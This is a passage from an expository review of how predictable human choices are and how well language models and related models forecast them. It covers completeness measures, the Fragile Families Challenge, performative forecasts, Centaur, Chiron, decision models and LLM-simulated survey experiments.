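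### Noise ceilings and completeness

The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach, given how inconsistent people's choices are and what data is available. Suppose that 75% of people accept a certain gamble, and nothing in the data separates those who accept from those who refuse. No model can do better than predicting that each person will accept, which is right 75% of the time. Better data can raise the ceiling. For example, knowing who has recently lost money may help researchers identify some of the people who refuse.

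Asking people the same questions twice gives a rough ceiling on how accurately their answers can be predicted. Researchers who built models of 1,052 real people from interviews reported normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. But the true ceiling can be higher or lower than this repeat rate. If someone drinks tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the rest, in no particular order, always predicting tea is right 80% of the time, while her choices on any two mornings match only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The forecast's normalised accuracy is 118%. The repeat rate can also be too high, because people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them just to be consistent.

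The credit that normalised accuracy gives for blind guessing disappears in a measure that Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, call "completeness", the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest possible error)

Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, a model is right 64% of the time, and the ceiling is 75%. The error rates are then 50%, 36% and 25%, so the model has removed 14 of the 25 removable points of error, and its completeness is 56%. Dividing 64 by 75 would give 85%, which makes the model seem close to the ceiling. The two measures differ more in the earlier example, where a model matches 68% of answers and the most popular option matches 66%. With a ceiling of 80%, that model's normalised accuracy is also 85%,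 but its completeness is only 14%.

In the first example, a better model could gain 11 points from the same data. Gaining the last 25 points would require new measurements. A useful new measurement raises the ceiling, which makes existing models less complete. If the ceiling rose to 90%, the unchanged model would be only 35% complete.

To estimate the ceiling, Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table. They group cases with identical recorded features, find the best single prediction for each group, and test those predictions on held-out data. This works only if each group contains many cases, which is common in laboratory experiments and rare elsewhere. In an earlier version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), they applied the method to the sums of money that people consider as good as a given lottery. Cumulative Prospect Theory, a standard model of how people weigh risks,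 was 95% complete, although its individual predictions still had large errors. Predicting these valuations much better would require more information about the people or the lotteries. The best model of how people imitate random coin flips was only 24% complete, so the theories miss much of the pattern in people's attempts at randomness.

These percentages depend on which lotteries or games the experimenters chose. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) add that a high score means little if a model could have fitted almost any behaviour, and they test for this by fitting models to arbitrary patterns. The original measure also scores a theory only at the settings that fit best. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a "probabilistic" measure that considers all the predictions a theory allows and how likely the theory makes each one, so a theory scores lower if many of its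 possible settings predict badly. This seems closer to what a forecaster needs, since nobody knows the best settings in advance.

### Whether the unexplained variation is random

When a model misses some choices, the cause may be real randomness or a pattern too complicated for that model. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two using data from a game with two slot machines that have different average payouts. In each round, participants first make four plays on machines that the experimenters pick, then get either one free choice or six. With only one choice, it makes sense to play the machine that looks better. With six, trying the other machine can be worthwhile because participants can use what they learn in later plays. People's choices are more variable in the long games, even on the first free choice, when they have the same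 amount of evidence as in the short games.

The data covers 1,392 participants and about 1.27 million trials. The experimenters dictated the play in more than half of those trials, and the main test uses only the first free choice in each of 169,376 games. Luo and colleagues compared a simple statistical model with seven neural networks, which can learn far more complicated patterns. The simple model has three adjustable numbers: a bonus for the less familiar machine, a preference for left or right, and the amount of noise. If the extra variability in long games came from a complicated pattern, the networks should have improved most on those games and narrowed the gap in accuracy.

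| Predictor | Short games | Long games | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Neural networks, not told who is playing | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Simple model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Neural networks, told who is playing | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |

The network figures are averages over the seven designs, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded accuracies. Networks given the player's identity were about two points more accurate on both kinds of game, so the gap hardly changed. Adding information from a player's earlier games did not remove it either. On players' very first games, the networks had a smaller gap than the simple model (7.5 points against 11.3), which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the networks found some extra pattern. That reading is doubtful, because the networks were less accurate than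 the simple model on both short and long first games.

The study makes it unlikely that the simple model was just too crude. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prove the choices are truly random, since the networks had no information about where players were looking, whether they were fidgeting or how bored they were. In earlier work they cite, people played identical games more than once. Some of the variation recurred from one repetition to the next, but a substantial part did not.

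Whether the remaining variation is random or just unmeasured makes little practical difference to a forecaster without eye trackers. Knowing when the variation rises is more useful. Within the long games, choices became more predictable as players had fewer plays left and less to gain from exploring. If this holds outside the laboratory, someone who has just moved to a town should be harder to predict than someone who has eaten at the same three restaurants for years, even for a model with equally good data on both.

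### The Fragile Families Challenge

Factors missing from the data have much more time to affect an outcome over several years than in a choice between slot machines, which takes seconds. The best-known test of long-range prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran with 160 teams of researchers and described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, covering the years from a child's birth around 2000 to age nine. The data came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children, as well as tests and home visits.

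The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They built their models using the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept the rest for scoring, so no team could succeed just by fitting its model to answers it had already seen.

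The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for a forecast that gives every family the average and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the squared errors are 20% smaller than predicting the average would give, which makes the typical error only about 11% smaller.

Salganik and colleagues also fitted a simple regression with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a closely related measure, at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression, and many others were worse. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than even the best predictions were to the true outcomes. They also tended to fail on the same families, mostly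 those with unusual outcomes. This suggests that the main problem was the data and the task rather than any team's technique.

### Why the predictions failed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted. They divide the model's errors into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error arises when people who look identical in the data turn out differently, and no method can remove it without changing the task. Learning error arises when a model has too few examples to estimate the average outcome for a group of such people correctly.

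The interviews turned up several sources of irreducible error. One boy, given the pseudonym Charles, was predicted to have grades of 3.15 on a four-point scale but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. A girl with a chaotic home did much better than predicted, with help from an elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt. That information existed, but nobody had collected it. A third child had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but the interviews revealed physical fights and calls to the police.

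Learning error was a serious problem too. The teams had 12,942 variables but only 2,121 families to learn from. Even if every variable were a yes-or-no question, there would be more possible combinations of answers than atoms in the universe. An expert who cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered only single variables and pairs would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate. Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but not learning error, which could get worse. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) adds that the outcomes were sparse and noisy, which makes events such as evictions hard to model.

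The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a single-variable regression was 0.01.

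A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Even for height, the complex models barely outperformed a regression on the child's sex and height percentile at age nine. Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer methods, such as models trained in advance on many other datasets. Much larger datasets may also help with long-run prediction, though asking the right questions can matter more than size. Cantrell and colleagues cite a comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large population register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

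All this is weaker evidence about predicting choices than it first appears, because eviction and redundancy are largely other people's decisions and six years is a long time to predict ahead. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, such as a day, and for outcomes that closely follow their own past values. A regular customer's next coffee order fits both descriptions.

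### New situations

A coffee order is also easy to predict because tomorrow's menu will be much the same as today's. Dokyun Lee argued in a 2026 talk that models fitted to past data can't be trusted in new situations, an argument Stafford summarises in *Predicting human behaviour*. Suppose a model has learned how many people bought a sandwich at £3, £4 and £5. Giving the right answer for £4 is only recall, and an answer for £4.50 fills a gap between known points. Neither shows that the model can make the forecasts someone would pay for, such as sales at £12 or, harder still, how people will react when the shop replaces its staff with a machine.

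Physics can extrapolate because its laws describe what produces the data, so the same mechanics covers a kicked ball and a rocket. Lee thinks language models have compressed a huge record of human behaviour without capturing the causes behind it. Their good scores may partly reflect recall, since many standard tests are in their training text, and slightly rewording a question can reverse their answers. People also differ from one another and change with experience. The most serious problem is that nobody can check a model on a truly new situation in advance, because there is no data from it yet. Stafford thinks this applies to all of psychology, and that any model of what people do will fail in new circumstances unless it also explains why they do it.

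One reply is that patterns in past behaviour may still hold in many new situations. A reader commenting on Stafford's essay makes this point briefly, noting that models of crowds and crime already predict behaviour reasonably well. The reply is stronger than that comment suggests, because how new a situation is depends on how one describes it. A phone released this morning has no sales history, but its price, size, brand and battery life all fall within familiar ranges. If buyers respond to those features much as they did last year, forecasting its sales only requires interpolating between known cases. Language models have also been trained on many explanations of why people do things, not just on records of situations and outcomes.

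Forecasts of choices in new situations are hard to check, but researchers can partly test them by withholding whole experiments from training, as they have done with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Forecasting contests go further by scoring predictions of events that have not yet happened. Success on these tests is a reason to trust forecasts in situations that are about as new. It is little reason to trust them when the patterns in people's choices change, as in the first weeks of a pandemic. Stafford therefore seems to go too far in concluding that the forecasts will be useless to the extent that a situation is novel. Still, anyone selling such forecasts should have to show which patterns carry over to new situations, which a high average score on familiar questions doesn't do.

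### Predictions that people learn about

A forecast can change people's choices if they hear about it. Suppose some supporters of a proposal stay home when they expect it to win easily, so that the share voting yes is 0.6 minus 0.2 times the published forecast. If a pollster publishes 60%, only 48% will vote yes. A forecast f comes true only if f = 0.6 − 0.2f, so the pollster would have to publish 50% to be right.

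Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever people's response to it is bounded and continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. For a single percentage, the real share can't be below a published forecast of 0% or above one of 100%. Since the real share changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point, and the forecast is correct there.

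To find that point, the forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If voters react half as strongly as the pollster assumed, publishing a forecast of 50% produces a vote of 55%, and the correct forecast would have been 54.5%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

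In practice, a small change in a forecast often causes an abrupt change in how people react. School counsellors, for instance, may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of success is below some cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a simple case in which no single forecast is right. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Publishing 50% therefore makes the probability 51%, and publishing 51% makes it 50%. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number slightly above it can still be right on average. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn such randomised forecasts from experience for any reaction, however abrupt.

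Forecasts that are right on average may still be of little use. In Perdomo's example, the randomised forecasts stay near 50% and explain none of the variation in what happens. Publishing 0% instead would lower the real probability to 1%, so the forecast would almost always be nearly right. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to push people towards whichever outcome is easiest to predict.

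In the extreme case, a person always does the opposite of what a forecaster tells her she will do. If her only options are tea and coffee, she chooses coffee when told tea and tea when told coffee, so no definite prediction that she hears can be correct. More knowledge doesn't help the forecaster. As *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) points out, it is physically possible to build a device that acts against any prediction it receives, even in a universe where the past fixes everything. A forecaster who announces tea and coffee equally often, at random, will get the overall shares right but every individual choice wrong. A friend who knows her habit and overhears the announcement can still predict her choice every time, provided the friend doesn't tell her the prediction.

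## Laboratory tests of models trained on human choices

People in psychology experiments aren't normally told what a model predicts they will choose, so they can't react to the prediction. Experimenters also fix the options and record every choice, which makes the laboratory the easiest place to test predictions. For decades, psychologists built a separate model for each kind of task. According to prospect theory, for example, people choosing between gambles give losses more weight than equal gains and give small chances too much weight. In choice prediction competitions, organisers published people's choices in one set of gambles, and researchers submitted models to predict the choices in another set.

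Models built for one task can be very good at it, as prospect theory is at predicting how people value lotteries. But prospect theory doesn't explain how someone learns a new game or remembers a list, so predicting many kinds of choice would require many models and a rule for when to use each.

### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover all these tasks with one model, Centaur. They first built a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include gambles, slot-machine games, memory tests and tasks in which people learn to sort objects into categories. The researchers turned each participant's whole session into text that gives the instructions and then, for each trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed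 and what they won.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They left those parameters unchanged and trained a set of extra ones, 0.15% as many, in a single pass through the data. This took about five days on one graphics processor. Training counted only errors in predicting participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict which key someone would press, not how an experimenter words instructions.

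Binz and colleagues score a model by the probability p that it gave to each choice a person actually made:

score = −(average of ln p)

The score for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person then did, so lower is better. A model that gave that choice 80% scores 0.22, while one that gave it only 10% scores 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A model that always gives each of two options 50% scores 0.69. Centaur's input for each prediction includes everything the participant has done so far in the session.

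### Tests on new people and new tasks

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and scored it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 specialist models from psychology and statistics, which together cover most of the experiments. Three further tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
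|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the specialist models in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialists. The improvement is real but not huge, and the comparison somewhat favours Centaur because each specialist model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could adjust its predictions to a participant's habits using the earlier part of the session.

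In one Psych-101 task, participants choose spaceships that take them to planets in search of treasure. A new cover story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur still predicted participants' choices well, so it had not just memorised what people do when they read about spaceships.

The changed structure was a slot-machine game with three options. Psych-101 contains games with two options and games with more than three, so Centaur had to generalize to a case between those in its training data. Its large lead over the specialist model is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had fitted that model to a game with two options. Random guessing among three options scores 1.10, so the specialist model had hardly transferred to the new game.

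Logical reasoning was the test furthest from the fine-tuning data, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept such experiments out of Psych-101. Centaur typically assigned people's actual answers about 31% more probability than Llama did. There was no specialist model for comparison, and the domain was new only to the fine-tuning, since Llama's own training data almost certainly included many logic puzzles. Centaur also did well on six more experimental designs absent from its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Smaller models and models without the fine-tuning were less consistent on these designs.

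Simulating a whole session is harder than predicting one choice at a time, because the model must continue from its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues had Centaur simulate the two-slot-machine game in which players get either one free choice or six. Its simulated players earned 54.1 points on average and real players 52.8, with similar amounts of deliberate exploration. In the spaceship task, Centaur's simulated players showed the same range of strategies as real players, with some planning ahead, some just repeating whatever was rewarded last time, and others mixing the two.

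The 64% accuracy that press reports often give for Centaur comes from a single test on four economic games, but Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, for instance, applies it to the whole series of experiments. In these games, participants had to guess what another player would do. That player was either a real person or an artificial agent with similar overall statistics. Binz and colleagues put Centaur in the participants' place, and it guessed right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about artificial agents. So the figure doesn't measure how often Centaur predicts participants' choices, even in those games. By coincidence, the typical probability Centaur gave to participants' actual choices in the main test is also about 64%. That isn't an accuracy either, because a model that always gave 64% to the right one of two options would name the right option every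 time.

### Superhuman memory and missing instructions

Several psychologists accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it resembles a human mind. When Bowers (2025) lengthened the lists in a digit-memory task, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, while most people can repeat about seven. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to. *Centaur: A model without a theory* concludes that nobody has severely tested the model and that nothing in it imposes the basic limits of human cognition.

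Although this doesn't matter much for predicting choices between gambles, it matters a lot for new situations. Centaur fits people's memory performance on lists of ordinary length, but a forecaster who relied on it for much longer lists would be badly wrong, and could not have foreseen the error from its good average score on Psych-101.

A second criticism concerns how Centaur gets its good scores. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks on which it performs best and altered its input text in three ways. They deleted the instructions in the first version and replaced them in the second with an order to output the letter J every time. (Live Science gives this order as "Please choose option A", which isn't the paper's wording.) In the third, they deleted everything except the list of keys the participant had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialist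 models on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two of the four when given only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

The first two results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The transcript of a session records what the participant saw, chose and won, and a human reader could work out most tasks from that without instructions. The participants never received the order to output J, and their recorded choices don't follow it, so a model meant to predict those choices should ignore the order.

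The third result is more damaging. People tend to repeat or alternate their key presses, and on two tasks, predictions based on this habit alone beat models that psychologists had designed for those tasks. Beating such models is therefore poor evidence that Centaur understands a task. But Centaur does use the rest of the text, since it scored better with the full original on all four tasks. Simple memorisation also can't explain its success with people who were not in the training data, as Live Science points out. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the approach but are enough to shift the burden of proof.

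The remaining objection is that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, say that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise objects to treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mechanisms. Binz and colleagues partly concede the point in their published conclusion, which leaves it to future research to turn the model into a theory. Orr and colleagues note that an early version of the Centaur paper claimed a unified model of cognition and that the published version toned this down. Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication.

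Although Centaur doesn't explain people's choices, Binz and colleagues showed in one small experiment that it can help researchers find what a theory is missing. People in the experiment chose between two products using four expert ratings. The researchers started with a hypothesis generated by a language model, that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only if there is a tie. They wrote this as a formula and looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A revised formula, which always gives some weight to both rules, fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

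### The same person in a different task

A more basic obstacle to predicting individuals is that Psych-101 doesn't link one person's choices across experiments, so Centaur can't learn whether someone who gambles boldly also shares generously. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected data that includes such links. They recruited 601 Americans online and gave each of them tasks from two of four groups, with three tasks in each group. The public part of the dataset contains 261,551 choices.

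Their model, Cross-Centaur, reads what a person did in one task and a description of another task, then predicts that person's choices in the second task one by one. They built it on a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they first trained on Psych-101. On people it had not seen, it typically gave the actual choices 4 to 9% more probability than the version trained on Psych-101 alone. (Asano and colleagues call that version Centaur, but it is much smaller than the original.)

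Some of this gain came from training on the twelve tasks. To isolate the part that came from information about the person, Asano and colleagues replaced the participant's earlier choices with somebody else's, or left them out. The last column of this table converts the difference between using the participant's own earlier choices and using somebody else's into extra probability for the actual choice.

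| Tasks to predict | Right person's choices | Another person's | None | Gain from the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine games | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 | 2.4% |
| Risk, reward and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 | 7.0% |
| Categories and estimates | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 0.6% |
| Cooperation and fairness | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 | 5.5% |

So people behave somewhat consistently from one task to another, mainly in how they handle risk and treat others. Their choices in the old task improve the model's predictions only slightly, partly because the model also sees their earlier choices in the new task, which soon reveal most of the same information. The consistency may not reflect a lasting trait. The median participant finished in 36 minutes, and someone who was tired or careless in one task was probably still tired or careless in the next.

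The gains almost disappeared on tasks that Asano and colleagues had kept out of the new training. Cross-Centaur did better than the Psych-101 version on nine of the twelve tasks, though by less than 0.01 on seven of those nine, and did worse on the other three. In one slot-machine task, Cross-Centaur's simulated players differed less from one another than the real players did.

### Chiron

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, went far beyond laboratory tasks and trained a model called Chiron for three aims at once. The first is to measure psychological traits. Chiron reads a person's writing or questionnaire answers and produces scores on 109 traits, such as anxiety or openness. The second is to predict answers that the same person gave but that the researchers withheld. The third is to reproduce how a whole group responds in an experiment,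 including how much its members differ. Training minimises a single weighted sum:

total error = individual error + 8 × measurement error + group error

Ye and colleagues expected the first aim to help the second, because the model must summarise a person's traits before it predicts their answers. The data includes 288,307 personal records, about 1.4 million answers and 78 social science experiments. The base model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model.

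Chiron's trait scores had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's own reports, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models. A correlation of 0.39 means that the scores account for only about 15% of the differences between people.

Chiron predicted 50.4% of individuals' withheld answers exactly, averaged over 29 domains. Given the same information, three general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, predicted 39.3% to 41.8%. The comparison did not include OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest public models. Most of these predictions aren't about choices in the everyday sense, because 23 of the 29 domains are questionnaires and attitude surveys.

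Chiron's lead over the best rival was also about ten points in the 25 domains it had trained on (52.2% against 42.5%), but only about two in the four it hadn't (39.1% against 37.0%). Even those four were not all new, because three of the questionnaires had supplied data for the measurement training. For many questionnaires, Chiron had also learned from the answers of 12,000 other respondents, which its rivals never received. An ordinary statistical model fitted to those answers would be a fairer comparison, but Ye and colleagues compared Chiron only with language models.

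Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on 63 experimental studies and tested it on 15 others. They measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Chiron's average error was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for the three general-purpose models.

Variance collapse probably accounts for much of that gap. Suppose a new message raises people's average rating by half a point, and ratings within each group have a spread of one point, so d is 0.5. If a model predicts the same half-point rise but its simulated people have a spread of only 0.1, its d is 5. Its error is then 4.5, even though it predicted the change in the average exactly. Consistent with this, the unmodified Qwen model, whose simulated people varied more than those of the larger models, had an error of 0.798.

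Chiron's lead was much smaller on the direction of effects, which doesn't depend on the spread. It got 38 of 42 right, and the other models got 33 to 35. It was also better at recognising when an experiment had found no effect, with 14 correct cases against 2 to 5, but it missed more real effects. Across both kinds of case, it judged 34 of 53 comparisons correctly, about the same as the other models.

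A further problem is that Chiron learned about groups from synthetic participants. Published studies usually report averages and spreads without each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues took answers generated by several language models and edited them until each group matched the published statistics. All 23,191 of Chiron's training "respondents" for experiments were made this way. The test results are still informative about averages, spreads and effects, because those come from real people, but they can't show that any simulated participant answers as a real person would. For example, someone who distrusts managers may also tend to refuse overtime, and the published statistics would rarely reveal whether the same people did both.

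The 15 test studies may not be fully independent of the training studies either. Ye and colleagues didn't split any study between the training and test data, but the labels suggest that eight of the 15 come from the same articles as training studies. For example, one article's study 2a is in the test data and its study 2b is in the training data. Studies from the same article often share a theory, a scenario and a questionnaire, so they make a much easier test than studies from a new article would.

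### Decision models

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks that include economic games and personality questionnaires. General-purpose models were better at predicting averages but understated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data preserved more of these differences but were often worse at predicting individuals. Fine-tuning on more varied behavioural data could improve both.

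Decision models are a new type of AI model that takes a situation and a list of options and directly returns a probability for each option. A language model writes out an answer instead, so a researcher who wants the spread of answers has to ask it many times. Developers built decision models for jobs such as sorting customer requests, not for imitating people.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten decision models with eight language models on two kinds of score. One measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human one. The other compares a randomly chosen answer from the model with a randomly chosen human answer, and the model wins if its answer is more common among people. A model that always gave the most popular answer could never lose on the second score, even though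 it would imitate most people badly.

The first setting was a survey that asked American households how they would react if their earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%, and gave them seven possible answers. The four leading decision models matched the spread of answers better than every language model did. Most language models did worse than a forecast that gives all seven answers equal probability. Neither type of model was consistently better at matching typical answers.

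The second setting was a group of economic games about sharing, trust and risk. The leading decision models were closer to the spread of human choices in 79 of 80 comparisons, but every language model was better at typical answers. Several language models beat real people at this, since people often do something unusual. A charity should therefore prefer a language model for predicting the most common donation, but a decision model for predicting how many people will give nothing.

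The third setting was a real hiring process in which applicants for call-centre work chose between an ordinary office job and one with some flexibility, such as working from home, at various wages. As the flexible job's pay fell, the share of applicants who wanted it shrank gradually, because they valued flexibility differently. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual change. The language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other, as if all applicants valued flexibility equally.

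Saxena and colleagues warn that some of the human data may have been in the models' training text, since all of it was public before the models were trained. They also corrected for inattentive applicants. They estimate that 25 to 30% of applicants chose at random, while nearly all the models had rates below 10%, mostly near zero. The comparison removes random choices from both sides, so it shows how well the models predict attentive applicants. An employer who wanted to forecast real applications would have to add the random choices back.

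### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Laboratory data is useful for testing whether a model has learned how people respond to rewards, risks and one another. An experimenter can change one thing, such as the size of a prize, and see whether the model's predictions change as people's choices do. Records of everyday behaviour rarely allow this. Shops often cut prices just before a holiday, for instance, so a model trained on sales records may overestimate the effect of discounts by including purchases that people would have made anyway.

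The experiments leave out much that shapes choices outside the laboratory. Participants choose from a short list of options, while someone looking for a flat first has to decide which areas to consider, whom to ask and when to stop looking. The stakes are also usually small. Asano and colleagues paid £5 plus a bonus, and a person who takes risks for a bonus may be very careful with a mortgage. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 contains only tasks that work as text, mostly about learning and decisions, and that its participants are mainly from Western, educated and rich societies. The dataset also contains little information about participants' characteristics, such as age, personality or income.

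The call-centre experiment comes closest to ordinary life, since the applicants wanted a real job. But the researchers chose the two options and set the wages, and the models only had to predict the choices of a group. A more direct test could, for example, check whether adding participants' choices between gambles to their age and income improves predictions of which insurance they buy over the next year. The published studies have not tested Centaur or Cross-Centaur this way.

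## Tests of language models as stand-ins for groups of people

Training a model on records of human choices, as Binz and colleagues did for Centaur, takes data that most researchers don't have. A method that doesn't need such records, often called silicon sampling, is to ask an ordinary language model to play the part of the respondents. It requires no human answers to the question being studied, so it could in principle forecast the results of a survey or experiment that nobody has run.

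### How a simulated experiment works

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a message about protecting grandparents makes people more willing to get a flu vaccine. A researcher describes a respondent to a language model, such as a 58-year-old woman from Ohio who left school at 18 and votes Republican. The researcher then gives the model the message and the survey question, and asks how she would answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The researcher repeats this with thousands of descriptions that together match the population in age, region and politics, and runs another batch of prompts without the message. If the answers average 4.6 with the message and 4.3 without it, the simulated treatment effect is 0.3 points.

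Studies differ in how they select a model's answers and set up the simulated people. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) set their models to always give the single most likely answer, while other researchers draw several answers at random. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) based each simulated person's description on a real participant's earlier answers and put the same simulated person in both conditions, in separate sessions. A real person would remember the first session, so ordinary experiments have to compare different people, who may differ by chance.

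### The *Nature* study

The best-known test of the method is a study that Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, filing their plans before seeing any results. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the respondents and compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

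GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the experimental results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Shao and colleagues, who reanalysed the released data, give a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had a hypothesis. The figure of 0.85 that is still cited comes from a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used a slightly different set of effects.

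The correlation was also high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended. Its training text could have described some of the other experiments, but memorization can't be the main explanation for the result. Several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did well too.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested language models on 15 megastudies, very large experiments that each test many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower but comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts. The treatments in a megastudy usually aim at the same outcome, so the differences between them are probably small and hard for anyone to predict.

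GPT-4 had matched experts before, in predicting the results of a single large experiment about emotions and gender. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports that predictions correlated with the results at 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that in the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. People and the model must therefore make partly different mistakes.

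### Good rankings, wrong sizes

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. According to Bickley, it typically estimated them at about twice their real size. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but the errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, as large as if the model had predicted no effect for any message.

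GPT-4's actual performance was close to this example. Shao and colleagues calculate that its squared errors were only 10% smaller than those of a forecast that every effect is zero. When they shrank the predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies in the archive, the improvement rose to 66%. The original predictions already contained information about which treatments work better, but using it to forecast effect sizes requires a set of similar experiments with known results.

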